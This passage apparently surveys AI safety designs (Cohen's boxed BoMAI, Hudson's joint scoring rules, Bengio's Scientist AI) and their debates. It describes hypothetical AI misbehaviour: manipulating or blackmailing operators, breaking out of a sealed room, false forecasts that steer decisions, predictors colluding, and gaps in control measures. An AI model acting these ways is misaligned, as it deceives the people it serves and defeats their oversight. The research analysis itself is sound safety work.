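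The two models can lead to very different plans. An AI using the stored-number model might persuade the operator to start, after leaving, a process that eventually overwrites the memory with a 1. The AI would then have a use for power in the outside world. Cohen wrote on the forum that it took him months to notice this problem.

The problem also limits what Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams can establish. In a diagram of the sealed room, no chain of arrows runs from the AI's actions through the outside world to the current episode's rewards. An AI that used the stored-number model would act as if such a chain existed. Cohen and colleagues concluded that a diagram with good properties does not guarantee good behaviour.

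### Penalising memory

Observations can't separate the two models, so the starting weights must distinguish them. Cohen and colleagues give each world-model a limited workspace of ℓ memory cells during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Nothing leaves the room while the door is closed, so an accurate model can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and compute afterwards what happened there. The stored-number model has to produce a reward during the episode that depends on later events outside, so it has to simulate those events in the limited workspace.

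The AI therefore gives less starting weight to models with a larger workspace:

w(ν) ∝ β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

With β = 0.5, ten extra cells make a model 1,024 times less likely at the start. The 2021 version replaces ℓ with ℓ + log₂ S, where S is the number of internal states of the machine that runs the model. Without this change, a model could avoid the penalty by using more states, since doubling the number of states has the same effect as adding a memory cell. The new formula also divides by S² and by the number of machines with S states, which allows a proof that the AI's initial uncertainty is finite.

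The safety result depends on what they call the Space Requirements Assumption. It holds that any world-model that is not benign, and whose predictions for the AI's actual behaviour are within a very small error ε of the truth, needs more memory during an episode than the correct model μ. Under this assumption, they prove that

lim P(the AI's chosen model is benign in every episode after some point) = 1 as β → 0.

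After enough episodes, the chosen model predicts to within ε and, if β is small enough, very probably uses no more memory than μ. An equally accurate model that was not benign would use more, so a chosen model that meets both conditions must be benign. Designers can get 99.9 per cent confidence by making β small enough, but the theorem does not give the required β or number of episodes. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

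A small β makes the AI slower to learn. With β = 0.01, an accurate model that needs 50 more cells than a crude one starts with 10¹⁰⁰ times less weight. If the accurate model gives each episode's events twice the probability that the crude one does, it takes about 330 episodes to catch up. Until then, the AI could be planning with the crude model.

### Testing the memory assumption

Cohen and colleagues checked a simpler claim, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They found suitable entries for ten tasks on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard tasks for learning programs. For each task, they picked the smallest neural-network program that scored above the median. They measured a program's memory by the width of its widest hidden layer and a task's size by the number of variables that describe its state.

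| Variables in the task | Width of the smallest above-median network |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 64 and 128 (two tasks) |
| 11 | 64 and 110 (two tasks) |
| 24 | 400 and 1,600 (two tasks) |

Larger tasks mostly needed wider networks, but this is weak support for the assumption. Ten programs by different people are a small sample, and programmers often choose layer widths by habit rather than looking for the smallest that works. The two tasks with 24 variables are versions of the same walking robot, yet their network widths differ by a factor of four. The evidence also comes from different tasks, whereas the assumption is about two models of the same room, only one of which includes events outside. The team did not claim to have settled the question, and said that a better test would use one environment that contains another, but they had found no data for it.

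David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, raised a difficulty with the draft's version of the assumption, which concerned computing time rather than memory. When an operator rates a plan, they imagine what would happen if someone carried it out. To predict the rating, even a benign model may need a rough picture of the future outside the room, and a model that isn't benign might reuse that picture with little extra computation. Cohen answered that the operator would not imagine everything the model needed to predict. The current assumption can still hold despite some reuse, since a small enough β makes even one extra memory cell decisive, but it fails if the harmful model needs no extra memory.

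### Convincing answers and correct ones

BoMAI maximises the operator's ratings, and a convincing wrong answer can be rated as highly as a correct one. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano called this the main obstacle to competing with other AI systems. People who relied on BoMAI would get answers that looked good, and would soon fall behind rivals with less restricted AI advisers. Another reader argued that the system could not solve any problem harder than manipulating its operator. Wei Dai thought it over 90 per cent likely that, in a long enough conversation, BoMAI's best strategy would be something like hypnosis, or talking the operator into a world view that favours generosity to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found that current models already persuade people better than champion debaters, which makes this harder to dismiss. Wei Dai suggested limiting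 the number and length of the answers, but that would remove some of the free conversation that distinguishes this design.

Cohen expected manipulation to be fairly hard compared with other tasks, and he thought people could survive and correct it if it happened. For example, they could seal in a second person who watches the operator and can cancel the episode's rewards. A cancer researcher could also ask for a research proposal, test it outside, and return better able to judge the next one. The papers suggest asking, in a separate episode, for the best argument that a proposal will fail.

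Wei Dai replied that the AI would write that argument to be convincing too, so the operators would need a counterargument, and so on. If every claim has three possible objections and the chain runs five levels deep, the operators have 363 objections to go through. Wei Dai also thought that blocking one form of manipulation and trying again gave the AI more chances to find a form that did lasting damage. Cohen was not persuaded, because the AI would aim only at reward within the episode.

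One reader thought a gullible operator makes the system safer, because an AI that can easily get full reward by fooling the operator has no reason to try anything harder, such as breaking out of the room. Making the operator harder to fool would then make a breakout more attractive. Cohen attributed the safety instead to the secure room, which leaves the AI no use for outside power, but he accepted the reader's conclusion for a room that is not secure. Efforts to get better answers by making the operator harder to fool may therefore increase the AI's incentive to break out of an insecure room.

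The 2021 version describes two variants meant to favour correct answers. One uses a method called debate, in which two AIs in the room argue opposite sides of a yes/no question and the operator decides who wins. Both lose if the door opens early. Without the room, each AI would have a reason to seek power in the outside world and settle the question in its own favour. The hope is that each AI will expose the other's false arguments, although Wei Dai worried that an AI about to lose might claim that its opponent was hacking the judge's mind.

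In the other variant, the AI scores higher when the operator makes better predictions. At the end of the episode, the operator reads a description of some event and types the probability q that it will happen. The AI maximises the expected value of its score, which is log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it does not. This is a proper scoring rule, so an AI that assigns the event a probability of 80 per cent does best by getting the operator to type 0.8. The AI learns how such events turn out from a log of past ones. It is designed to treat future entries in the log as independent of what it writes, so it has no incentive to try to influence them.

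This arrangement rewards useful information even if it doesn't answer the question. Cohen had described a similar idea on the forum and joked that an AI asked about curing cancer might teach the operator economics instead, because the operator had more to learn about economics. He suggested choosing events related to the question.

### Harm that nobody planned

An unambitious AI gains nothing by hiding a flaw in a design so that it can escape later, but it also has no incentive to avoid flaws that the operator won't notice before the episode ends. One reader imagined it recommending wind farms that killed so many birds that pests multiplied. The episode would be over and the AI rewarded long before anyone discovered this.

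Wei Dai's larger worry was that ideas shaped to win over one operator might spread after the operator left, and that a persuasive but false philosophy could permanently limit what humanity achieves. Cohen replied that the AI would optimise for the operator's approval, not for spreading ideas, and that an outcome as unusual as a catastrophe was unlikely without optimisation pressure towards it. This seems reasonable for an extreme outcome like extinction, but it is less reassuring about ideas that spread, since the qualities that win over the operator may also win over other people.

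Cohen and colleagues worried more about blackmail than ordinary deception. The AI could threaten damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They argued that such a threat would hardly be credible, because the AI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That defence works only if the operator uses nothing the AI said in that episode, and it does not help an operator who is unknowingly acting for the AI.

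### Before the guarantee applies

The safety theorem applies only after some unknown number of episodes and allows any finite number of bad ones first. A reader of the draft pointed out that trial and error could achieve the same long-run result without any special treatment of memory. Whenever the AI acted on a false belief about stored rewards, the result would count against that belief, so the AI could make the mistake only finitely many times, though even one mistake might be a disaster. Cohen answered that he had designed the proof so that the dangerous predictions would disappear without anyone having to test them.

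For the early period, he and his co-authors offer only an informal argument. The AI would quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrated this, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, but such lessons don't rule out the stored-number model, which also predicts zeros after the door opens unless someone later alters the memory.

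In the comment that won the largest prize, $120, Wei Dai suggested that the shortest program that predicts the operator well might simulate a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings could predict the operator accurately until the AI relied on their predictions, then change them to manipulate people in our world. Cohen put the chance that such models would dominate for a time at about one in five, which he conceded was very high. His draft penalised slow programs, and he later replaced that rule with the memory penalty. The new rule penalises simulating a civilisation during an episode, but the beings could presumably do most of their planning between episodes, when memory is unlimited.

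### An algorithm nobody can run

No real computer could run BoMAI. It would have to simulate the entire world, along with countless alternatives, and then compare every possible plan for the episode. With just two options at each of 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of actions, or about 10³⁰. Running it might also be wrong in itself, because it could simulate people who suffer. When the forum user cousin_it asked how the AI would avoid this, Cohen acknowledged that the design did nothing to prevent it.

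Cohen and colleagues compare BoMAI to minimax, which chooses a move by searching all possible continuations of a game. Minimax is impractical for chess, but programs such as AlphaZero built on it. They hope that builders of practical systems can adopt the sealed room and the memory penalty. On the forum, Cohen suggested replacing the exhaustive search with one that samples promising plans, and said that researchers would have to check whether each shortcut preserved the safety result. A practical version would probably be a trained neural network, and the theorems do not show that training would make a network optimize only for the current episode.

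## Two predictors scored against each other

BoMAI's operator cannot act on an answer until the episode has ended. A design by Rubi Hudson, an economist at the University of Toronto, lets operators act on forecasts immediately, and the episode ends only once the outcome is known. Two or more predictors answer the same question, and each is rewarded for forecasting better than the others. The design aims to prevent one kind of manipulation, in which a predictor steers its readers towards outcomes that are easy to forecast.

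### When a forecast moves the outcome

A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens when it can. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance p of a run on a bank, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The real chance then becomes

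f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are self-confirming because f(p) = p at those points. Oesterheld and colleagues count only such forecasts as honest, since they match what the AI expects after people read them.

Suppose the newspaper scores the AI by squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. The expected error is 0.09 for a forecast of 10 or 90 per cent and 0.24 for 60 per cent. Announcing a run as certain raises its real chance to 94.6 per cent and gives an expected error of 0.054. The AI therefore scores best with a forecast that is false and harms the bank.

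As in Armstrong's simulation, the expected squared error is the forecast's inaccuracy plus the outcome's unpredictability. If q is the real chance, this comes to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

A forecaster that cannot influence the outcome can improve its score only by being more accurate, but one that can influence it also gains by giving up some accuracy to make the outcome more certain.

This can happen even when there is only one honest forecast and a change in the forecast changes the real chance by a smaller amount. Suppose the honest forecast is 60 per cent and each percentage point above that adds a quarter of a point to the real chance. The forecast with the best expected score is then 65 per cent, and the real chance is 61.25 per cent. If each point adds half a point instead, the forecast with the best expected score is 100 per cent and the real chance is 80 per cent.

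Changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has cases like this one, where only one forecast is honest and a different forecast scores higher. They also show that if the world's response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero. In a simulation with five outcomes and 948 random responses, the highest-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the real probabilities, which is about the error from misjudging two outcomes by 7 percentage points each in opposite directions.

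With only two outcomes, special rules can make the error as small as the designers like if they know a limit on the forecast's influence, but the stakes become very uneven. If each point in the forecast moves the real chance by half a point, keeping the error below one percentage point with the team's exponential rule makes accuracy matter about 65 times as much near 67 per cent as near 50 per cent. Keeping the error below a tenth of a point raises that ratio to about 10¹⁸. The team proves that under every rule with this guarantee, the stakes grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper rules can reward manipulation in yes/no forecasts, and proposed a class of rules that avoids this in a model where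 users can also carry out audits.

Another option is to train a predictor to match past outcomes without giving it credit for influencing them. Under suitable conditions, the predictor reaches an honest forecast, but its starting point determines which one. Armstrong's deluded Oracle learned in much this way and reached the self-confirming forecast with the higher loss.

### Asking about each action separately

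A forecast affects the outcome through what its readers do, so an operator can ask for a separate forecast for each thing they might do. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with an epidemic. Suppose officials order social distancing only if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50 per cent. Distancing always prevents the infections, which otherwise always happen. No single forecast can then be right, but the pair of forecasts "many infections without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the officials do.

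This gives a predictor a new way to cheat. Suppose an operator can take action A, which has a 50 per cent chance of success, or action B, which has a 99 per cent chance. Success is worth 2.5 with A and 1 with B, so A is worth 1.25 on average and B 0.99. Given honest forecasts, the operator would choose A.

The predictor's expected squared error is 0.25 if the operator chooses A, and 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, if the operator chooses B. If the predictor reports a 20 per cent chance for A, A appears to be worth only 0.5, so the operator chooses B. The false report reduces the predictor's expected error by about 96 per cent, and nobody will discover that it was false because nobody tries A.

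*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example. A hospital provides extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 per cent. Some patients have a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. If the predictor gives one forecast per patient, it scores best by reporting exactly 70 per cent, just low enough that the hospital withholds the care. If it gives separate forecasts for each patient with and without extra care, it scores best by reporting 90 per cent without it and an even higher risk with it. In both cases, these patients don't get the extra care, and their risk of death stays at 90 per cent.

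Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that if an operator always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a lone predictor will be honest about the best action. The restriction on scoring rules matters because any other rule requires designers to write down which outcomes they prefer. Boeken and colleagues prove a more general version that covers operators who choose in other ways. If honest forecasts would lead an operator to pick the less predictable action, a predictor can even gain by lying about the action the operator ends up taking.

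### What it takes to keep one predictor honest

An operator can remove the incentive by taking every action some of the time, including bad ones, and dividing each score by the probability of the action taken. If the operator takes A only once in 100 decisions, the error on A is multiplied by 100 when A is taken. The expected total is then the sum of the errors on both actions, however often the operator takes each. In the example, honest forecasts give a total error of about 0.26, and reporting 20 per cent for A raises it to about 0.35.

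Hudson objects that people cannot credibly commit to taking a disastrous action at random, even with a small probability. A tiny probability does not help much in training, because a predictor would need millions of decisions to learn from an action taken once in a million.

Operators could instead reward the predictor according to how much they value the result. This gives it a reason to recommend the best action, but the operators would have to specify their values or rate the result afterwards. Hudson notes that rewarding a predictor based on their ratings encourages it to obtain good ratings through bribery or threats. Wei Dai and others found the same weakness in BoMAI.

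### Cancelling the reward for predictability

Hudson's joint scoring rule takes an ordinary proper score s for each predictor's forecast of the chosen action and subtracts the other predictor's score:

S₁ = s(p₁) − s(p₂) and S₂ = s(p₂) − s(p₁).

With more than two predictors, the rule subtracts the average score of the others. In the simplest form, the scores always add up to zero. Under squared error, the first predictor's expected score is

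S₁ = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The unpredictability term, q(1 − q), cancels because it affects both predictors equally. If both are honest, each expects a score of zero whether the operator chooses A or B. The first predictor cannot change p₂, so once the operator has chosen an action, that predictor's best forecast for the action is the honest one.

When the predictors disagree, the operator in the main version of the design believes the more favourable forecast for each action and then picks the action that looks best. The table shows the effect in the example, where both predictors forecast B honestly.

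| First predictor's forecast for A | Second predictor's forecast for A | Operator's choice | First predictor's expected score | Second predictor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | A | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

A predictor that lies alone does not change the operator's choice and loses 0.09. If both lie, the operator chooses B, but either predictor could gain 0.09 by switching to an honest forecast for A. An equilibrium is a set of forecasts in which no predictor can improve its score by changing only its own forecast, so the third row is not an equilibrium.

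This would fail if the operator believed the less favourable forecast. If both predictors falsely reported 20 per cent, neither could persuade the operator to try A by correcting its own forecast, so the lie would persist.

### The theorems

Hudson's main theorem covers two or more predictors that all know the true probabilities. With this scoring rule and the favourable reading of disagreements, honesty is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the operator takes the action they would take with full information, and all the predictors report the true probabilities for that action.

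The proof first shows that every predictor's expected score in equilibrium is zero. With two predictors, either can guarantee itself zero by copying the other, and they cannot both score above zero. Hudson then considers the two ways a lie could mislead the operator. If a predictor overstates how good a bad action is so that the operator takes it, another predictor can forecast that action honestly without changing the choice and earn a positive score. If all the predictors understate the best action's value, any one of them can report it honestly, get the operator to take that action and earn a positive score. Both cases contradict the first step.

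Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that treats outcomes alike and achieves this result must measure each predictor against the others in this way. Ordinary training for accuracy is therefore unlikely to produce honest forecasts.

An operator who doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecast can average the two instead, if their preferences meet a standard condition, as those of expected-value maximisers do. When both predictors report 20 per cent for A, one can raise its forecast to 60 per cent. The average becomes 40 per cent, which makes A look slightly better than B, and the predictor that raised its forecast gains 0.08. With three or more predictors, one may be unable to move the average far enough. The preprint *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that occasionally leaving out a random predictor solves this problem.

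The guarantee is weaker for actions the operator does not take. The predictors have no incentive to lie about them, but they may have no incentive to tell the truth either. In the example, even certain success with B is worth less than A's 1.25, so no forecast for B can change the operator's choice, and the predictors can report anything about it. An operator could require honesty about every action by always choosing one on which the predictors disagree, but then even slight random noise in their forecasts would lead the operator to take an arbitrary action. A more practical option is to randomise among actions the operator considers acceptable. This gives the predictors a reason to be honest about all of those actions, and the operator never has to take a terrible one.

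The actions also have to be specific. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. A predictor could still influence what the diner orders, perhaps by forecasting a poor meal so that the diner chooses something cheap. More detail leaves less room for influence but creates more options to compare. To reduce the number of comparisons, the operator can split the options in half, ask what would follow from choosing within each half, and repeat with the better half. Finding the best of 1,024 options this way takes ten comparisons.

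### Training against a copy

Hudson tested the rule in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated operator with random preferences usually chose the action that looked best. Training accounted for how changing a forecast would change the operator's choice, so a predictor trained alone had a direct incentive to steer that choice.

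The first experiment compared ordinary training for accuracy with two versions of the joint rule. In one, a predictor competed against an identical copy, and each training step treated the copy's forecasts as fixed. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts.

The predictor trained alone became the most accurate about the actions the operator took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and from that point the operator's results stopped improving. The predictor steered the operator away from actions it forecast badly, and this reinforced itself, because the worse a forecast became, the more the predictor gained by keeping the operator away from that action. Under both versions of the joint rule, accuracy across all actions and the operator's results kept improving.

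The second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to steer. Hudson compared the two versions of the joint rule with training that removed the incentive to steer by ignoring the forecast's effect on the choice. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as this training. Competing with slightly different forecasts reduced steering faster and further, and the operator also did better. Hudson suggests that when the forecasts differ, the more accurate predictor has an incentive to get the neglected action chosen. The main results held when the operator averaged the forecasts, when Hudson used squared error as the underlying score, and when more than two predictors competed.

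These experiments confirm that the mechanism can work when predictors have to learn it, which the theorems do not show. But the predictors were small networks that could output only probabilities, and Hudson trained them to stop steering in the same kind of environment where they had learned to do it. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a forum post about the project, Hudson calls the theory the main result because experiments on current models give limited evidence about more goal-directed ones. In the comments, he acknowledges that a predictor might learn to avoid steering only in situations like those used in training, though he thinks it would be somewhat unnatural for it to generalise that way.

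### When one predictor knows more

The theorems depend heavily on the assumption that all predictors have the same information. Suppose the first predictor has the true probabilities, while the second assigns A a 20 per cent chance of success and B a 50 per cent chance. If the first reports honestly, the operator chooses A, and the first predictor's expected score is (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09. If it instead repeats the second predictor's 20 per cent for A, the operator chooses B, and its expected score rises to (0.5 − 0.99)², or about 0.24. The first predictor therefore gains by steering the operator towards the action for which the second predictor's estimate is less accurate.

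Hudson acknowledges this in the forum post and considers using two copies of one model, which would have the same information. Each copy would have to treat the other's forecast as fixed, as causal decision theory recommends. If a copy instead expected the other's forecast to always match its own, it would expect a score of zero for every forecast and have no incentive to be accurate. The training procedure in the experiments held the copy's forecast fixed, but Hudson regards getting a capable model to reason this way as an open problem.

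He also hopes that equally capable models will have similar beliefs, so that a model gains little by guessing where its rival is weak, but he does not expect this to hold for sufficiently powerful models. He searched at length for a rule that works when predictors have private information, and he doubts that one exists. He conjectures that predictors that repeatedly publish forecasts could converge on what they would believe if they pooled their knowledge, but he has not ruled out that some would lie early on to mislead the others.

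A simpler design avoids the problem by having one predictor recommend an action and the other forecast its result. The first is rewarded according to how good the result is, and the second receives an ordinary proper score. Because the second predictor cannot change the choice, it gains nothing by giving a false forecast, even if it has more information than the first. However, the first predictor's reward again depends on the operator's rating, a dependence the joint rule was meant to avoid.

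Boeken and colleagues cite Hudson's rule as a notable solution, but propose another method that needs only one predictor. The operator estimates how unpredictable the outcome was and removes that part from the score, leaving only the inaccuracy, (p − q)². The estimate needs at least two observations of an action's results under the same forecasts, so the method might suit a hospital treating many similar patients, but not an operator making a one-off decision. The predictor can also still misreport its forecasts for actions the operator does not take, because doing so no longer raises its score but does not lower it either.

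### Collusion

Because the predictors' scores add up to zero, they cannot raise their combined score by coordinating. The 2024 preprint includes a theorem for the case where the operator averages the forecasts and any group of predictors can coordinate. The operator still chooses the right action, because if one predictor's lie leads to the wrong choice, the others can raise their scores by exposing it together.

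This covers predictors that care only about their scores. If two predictors both wanted the operator to choose B for some other reason, they could agree to report 20 per cent for A, and the joint rule would still give them zero, the same as if they had been honest. The only incentive to break the agreement would be the 0.09 that either could gain by doing so, and a predictor that valued B more than that would keep to it.

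### A message that wins release

In Hudson's model, a forecast can affect the world only through the operator's choice from a list of actions, and nobody can tamper with the scores. The escape message e breaks both conditions because it leads to the Oracle's release. A predictor that controlled the outside world could make its own forecasts come true or record any score it liked, and its rival's loss would not cancel that gain. The operator reads the forecasts before the episode ends, so a release could bring a reward within the episode, whereas the counterfactual Oracle has already shut down when its answer is read.

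A reader of Hudson's forum post raised a related case in which everyone expects Bob to win an election. A predictor able to act in the world could forecast a win for Alice and bribe Bob to drop out. Hudson agreed that such a predictor would have an incentive to do this, but replied that by default predictive models can only make predictions.

Answering with a table of probabilities gives some protection, since it leaves little room for persuasion. But Hudson thinks that useful forecasts would cover far more outcomes than the handful in his examples, and that people start to struggle with around ten. He suggests having AI systems debate how to group the outcomes for the operator, which would bring back persuasive text.

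Honest forecasts can also mislead, because they describe only what people would observe. If an action would secretly free the Oracle while the operator's screens looked normal, an accurate forecast of those screens would make the action look safe. Hudson treats this as a separate unsolved problem, so the joint rule does not protect against it.

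## Scientist AI: a predictor meant to have no goals

Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would estimate the probability that a statement such as "the Oracle has escaped" is true. This differs from forecasting what the operators' screens will show, which can miss an escape that the screens do not record. The designers also want the system to have no preference about what readers do with its answers, so that it would have no motive to manipulate them.

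The group set out its plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned much of the plan into definitions and theorems. Michael Cohen, who designed BoMAI, worked on both papers.

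### Intelligence without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but cannot act. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that has learned only to sort images according to the evidence has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its designers gave one category twice the weight of another. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its actions would be limited to stating probabilities.

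The case for leaving out goals is that each question has only one correct answer, the probability determined by the data and the system's starting assumptions. A perfectly trained predictor would always report that probability, so it could not choose a different answer for its effect on the reader. A counterfactual Oracle, by contrast, pursues a reward, and its design is meant to prevent manipulation from increasing that reward.

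A real neural network would only approximate the correct probability. Bengio's group expects the approximation to improve with more computing power, which would make the system safer. They expect agents trained by current methods to become less safe as computing power increases.

### From a question to a blocked action

The 2025 plan combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by weighing those theories. In the 2026 version, an "Explainer" generates hypotheses about unobserved facts that may bear on a question, and a "Predictor" estimates how likely they are and what would follow from them. A separate program, the scaffold, submits the questions and controls what is done with the answers.

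*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The check might run as follows, with invented numbers.

1. The scaffold asks how likely it is that an intruder will take control of the servers if the agent installs the patch.
2. The Explainer suggests a fact that would matter: the patch contains a hidden flaw.
3. The Predictor gives this a probability of 4 per cent. It puts the chance of an intrusion at 50 per cent with the flaw and 0.1 per cent without it.
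4. The weighted average is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.001, or about 2.1 per cent.
5. The scaffold asks the same question on the assumption that the agent does not install the patch. The answer is 0.1 per cent.
6. The scaffold compares the two answers and blocks the patch if the increase is too large.

A system that relied only on the most likely theory would assume there was no flaw, report 0.1 per cent and allow the patch. Weighing several theories keeps the less likely danger in the estimate.

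The 2025 paper would block an action whenever the probability of harm exceeded a fixed limit. Bengio and colleagues instead measure the increase in log-odds,

log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)),

where p is the probability of harm if the system goes ahead and p₀ the probability if it holds back. They define this rule for releasing an answer, and it extends to actions if there is a safe default. For the patch, the increase is about 3.1. With a limit of 1, which allows the odds of harm to rise by a factor of about 2.7, the scaffold would block it.

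This rule is stricter about rare harms than likely ones. The same limit blocks an action that raises the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, but allows one that raises it from 50 to 70 per cent. Operators could use a fixed limit as well.

Small increases can also add up. Ten actions that each add 0.5 to the log-odds would all pass, but together they could raise a risk of 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that designers must check the total risk separately, perhaps by setting a fixed limit on how much risk the system's actions can add in total.

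### Separating facts from claims

The Predictor would learn from a dataset that distinguishes facts from claims. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as something somebody said, a step Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation. For example, the dataset would state that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, rather than presenting the claim as fact.

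When the Predictor explains why someone made a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true. The Predictor therefore has to estimate whether unverified claims are true, and can learn which sources are reliable. An operator could ask separately whether the patch's maker called it safe and whether it is safe.

This is also how the design would deal with an escape that the screens do not show. Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the general problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out about the world, including things people cannot observe. FAR.AI's summary of a talk by Bengio, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, expresses the hope that the system "may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie".

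The hope depends on the Predictor giving a sentence its ordinary meaning. It might instead treat "the Oracle has escaped" as "people would say that the Oracle has escaped". Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor should settle on the ordinary meaning because one fact can explain many different reports and measurements. They treat this as an assumption to test experimentally. An escape that nobody notices would be a difficult test case because it leaves no reports to explain. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

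### Training on a fixed record

During training, the Predictor would try to explain a fixed set of past observations. If the data include last year's share prices, no answer it gives can change those prices, so it cannot improve its score by influencing anyone. Its score never depends on anything that happens after it answers, unlike that of a counterfactual Oracle, which is scored by comparing an erased forecast with the later outcome.

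In what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training, developers may record the effects of the Predictor's answers and include them in the data for a later version, but they must not reward the Predictor for those effects or use them to choose between versions. This forbids some ordinary business practices, such as trying two versions with customers and keeping the one that brings better results, because that would select for influence even if nobody intended it.

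The paper also gives a mathematical definition, under which swapping two possible futures should make no difference to training if they share the same past and were equally likely under the system's starting assumptions. In one example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time along a line, and the published forecast can shift the chance of a step to the right between 25 and 75 per cent. Every path has an equally likely mirror image. A predictor that treats mirror images alike cannot steer the marker to +5 from every starting point, because any pull towards +5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other.

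Such a predictor could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on whether a harmful outcome has equally likely counterparts. An Oracle's release has no obvious mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues say they have not analysed how many such symmetries exist in realistic cases.

### When readers act on the answer

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking for predictions about a world in which the AI does not exist or affects nothing else. Like a counterfactual Oracle's forecasts, these predictions have the drawback of leaving out how readers respond to them.

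The 2026 design can also predict the effects of its own answers. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, an AI rewarded for accuracy does best by announcing that a run is certain. Scientist AI would instead estimate the chance of a run for each forecast that the newspaper might publish. The scaffold would then look for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(run | the newspaper publishes q),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. It would find three such forecasts: 10, 60 and 90 per cent. To choose between them, it would follow a written rule that people can inspect, such as picking the one with the least predicted harm. In this case, the newspaper would publish 10 per cent. If no forecast satisfied the equation, the scaffold could choose the one that came closest.

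Heitzig objected that a system choosing among self-confirming forecasts is deciding other people's future. Scientist AI would still make that decision, but by a rule that people had written and could check. The people writing the rule would have to specify which harms matter, a step that a counterfactual Oracle does not require.

The Predictor also needs evidence about how people respond to its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. No one knows how well what the Predictor learns this way would apply to a real bank.

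This design still considers the world without an answer, because the scaffold compares the risk of harm with and without the forecast before releasing it.

### Predicting a manipulative author

A language model trained to continue text can produce manipulative writing without any goal of its own. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues raised the concern that an accurate predictor of text may reproduce what a manipulative author would write. Suppose an operator types the opening of a report on whether to release an Oracle, and the model assigns a 5 per cent probability that a manipulative AI wrote it. About one in 20 of its continuations would then read like that AI's work. A better model would imitate the AI more skilfully, so greater accuracy could make the text more dangerous.

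Contextualisation is the main defence against this. The training data presents a manipulative report as something a particular author wrote, and the operator asks whether the report's claims are true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that the Predictor would then have no incentive to imitate undesirable text. It cites Anthropic's finding that models trained on text about undesirable behaviour become more likely to behave that way.

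However, Bengio and colleagues also claim that their system could, in principle, predict text as well as an ordinary language model. A user could ask how likely each possible next word was in a report by a manipulative author, pick a likely one and repeat the question for the next word. The Predictor's answers would be honest, but unless the guardrail intervened, the user would end up with a manipulative report.

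The defence also needs a reliable way to label the training data. The 2026 paper describes what the labels should achieve but gives no finished algorithm for producing them. The short-term plan from 2025 is to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail, but such a model has already learned from unlabelled text. The full design avoids this by training a new model from scratch.

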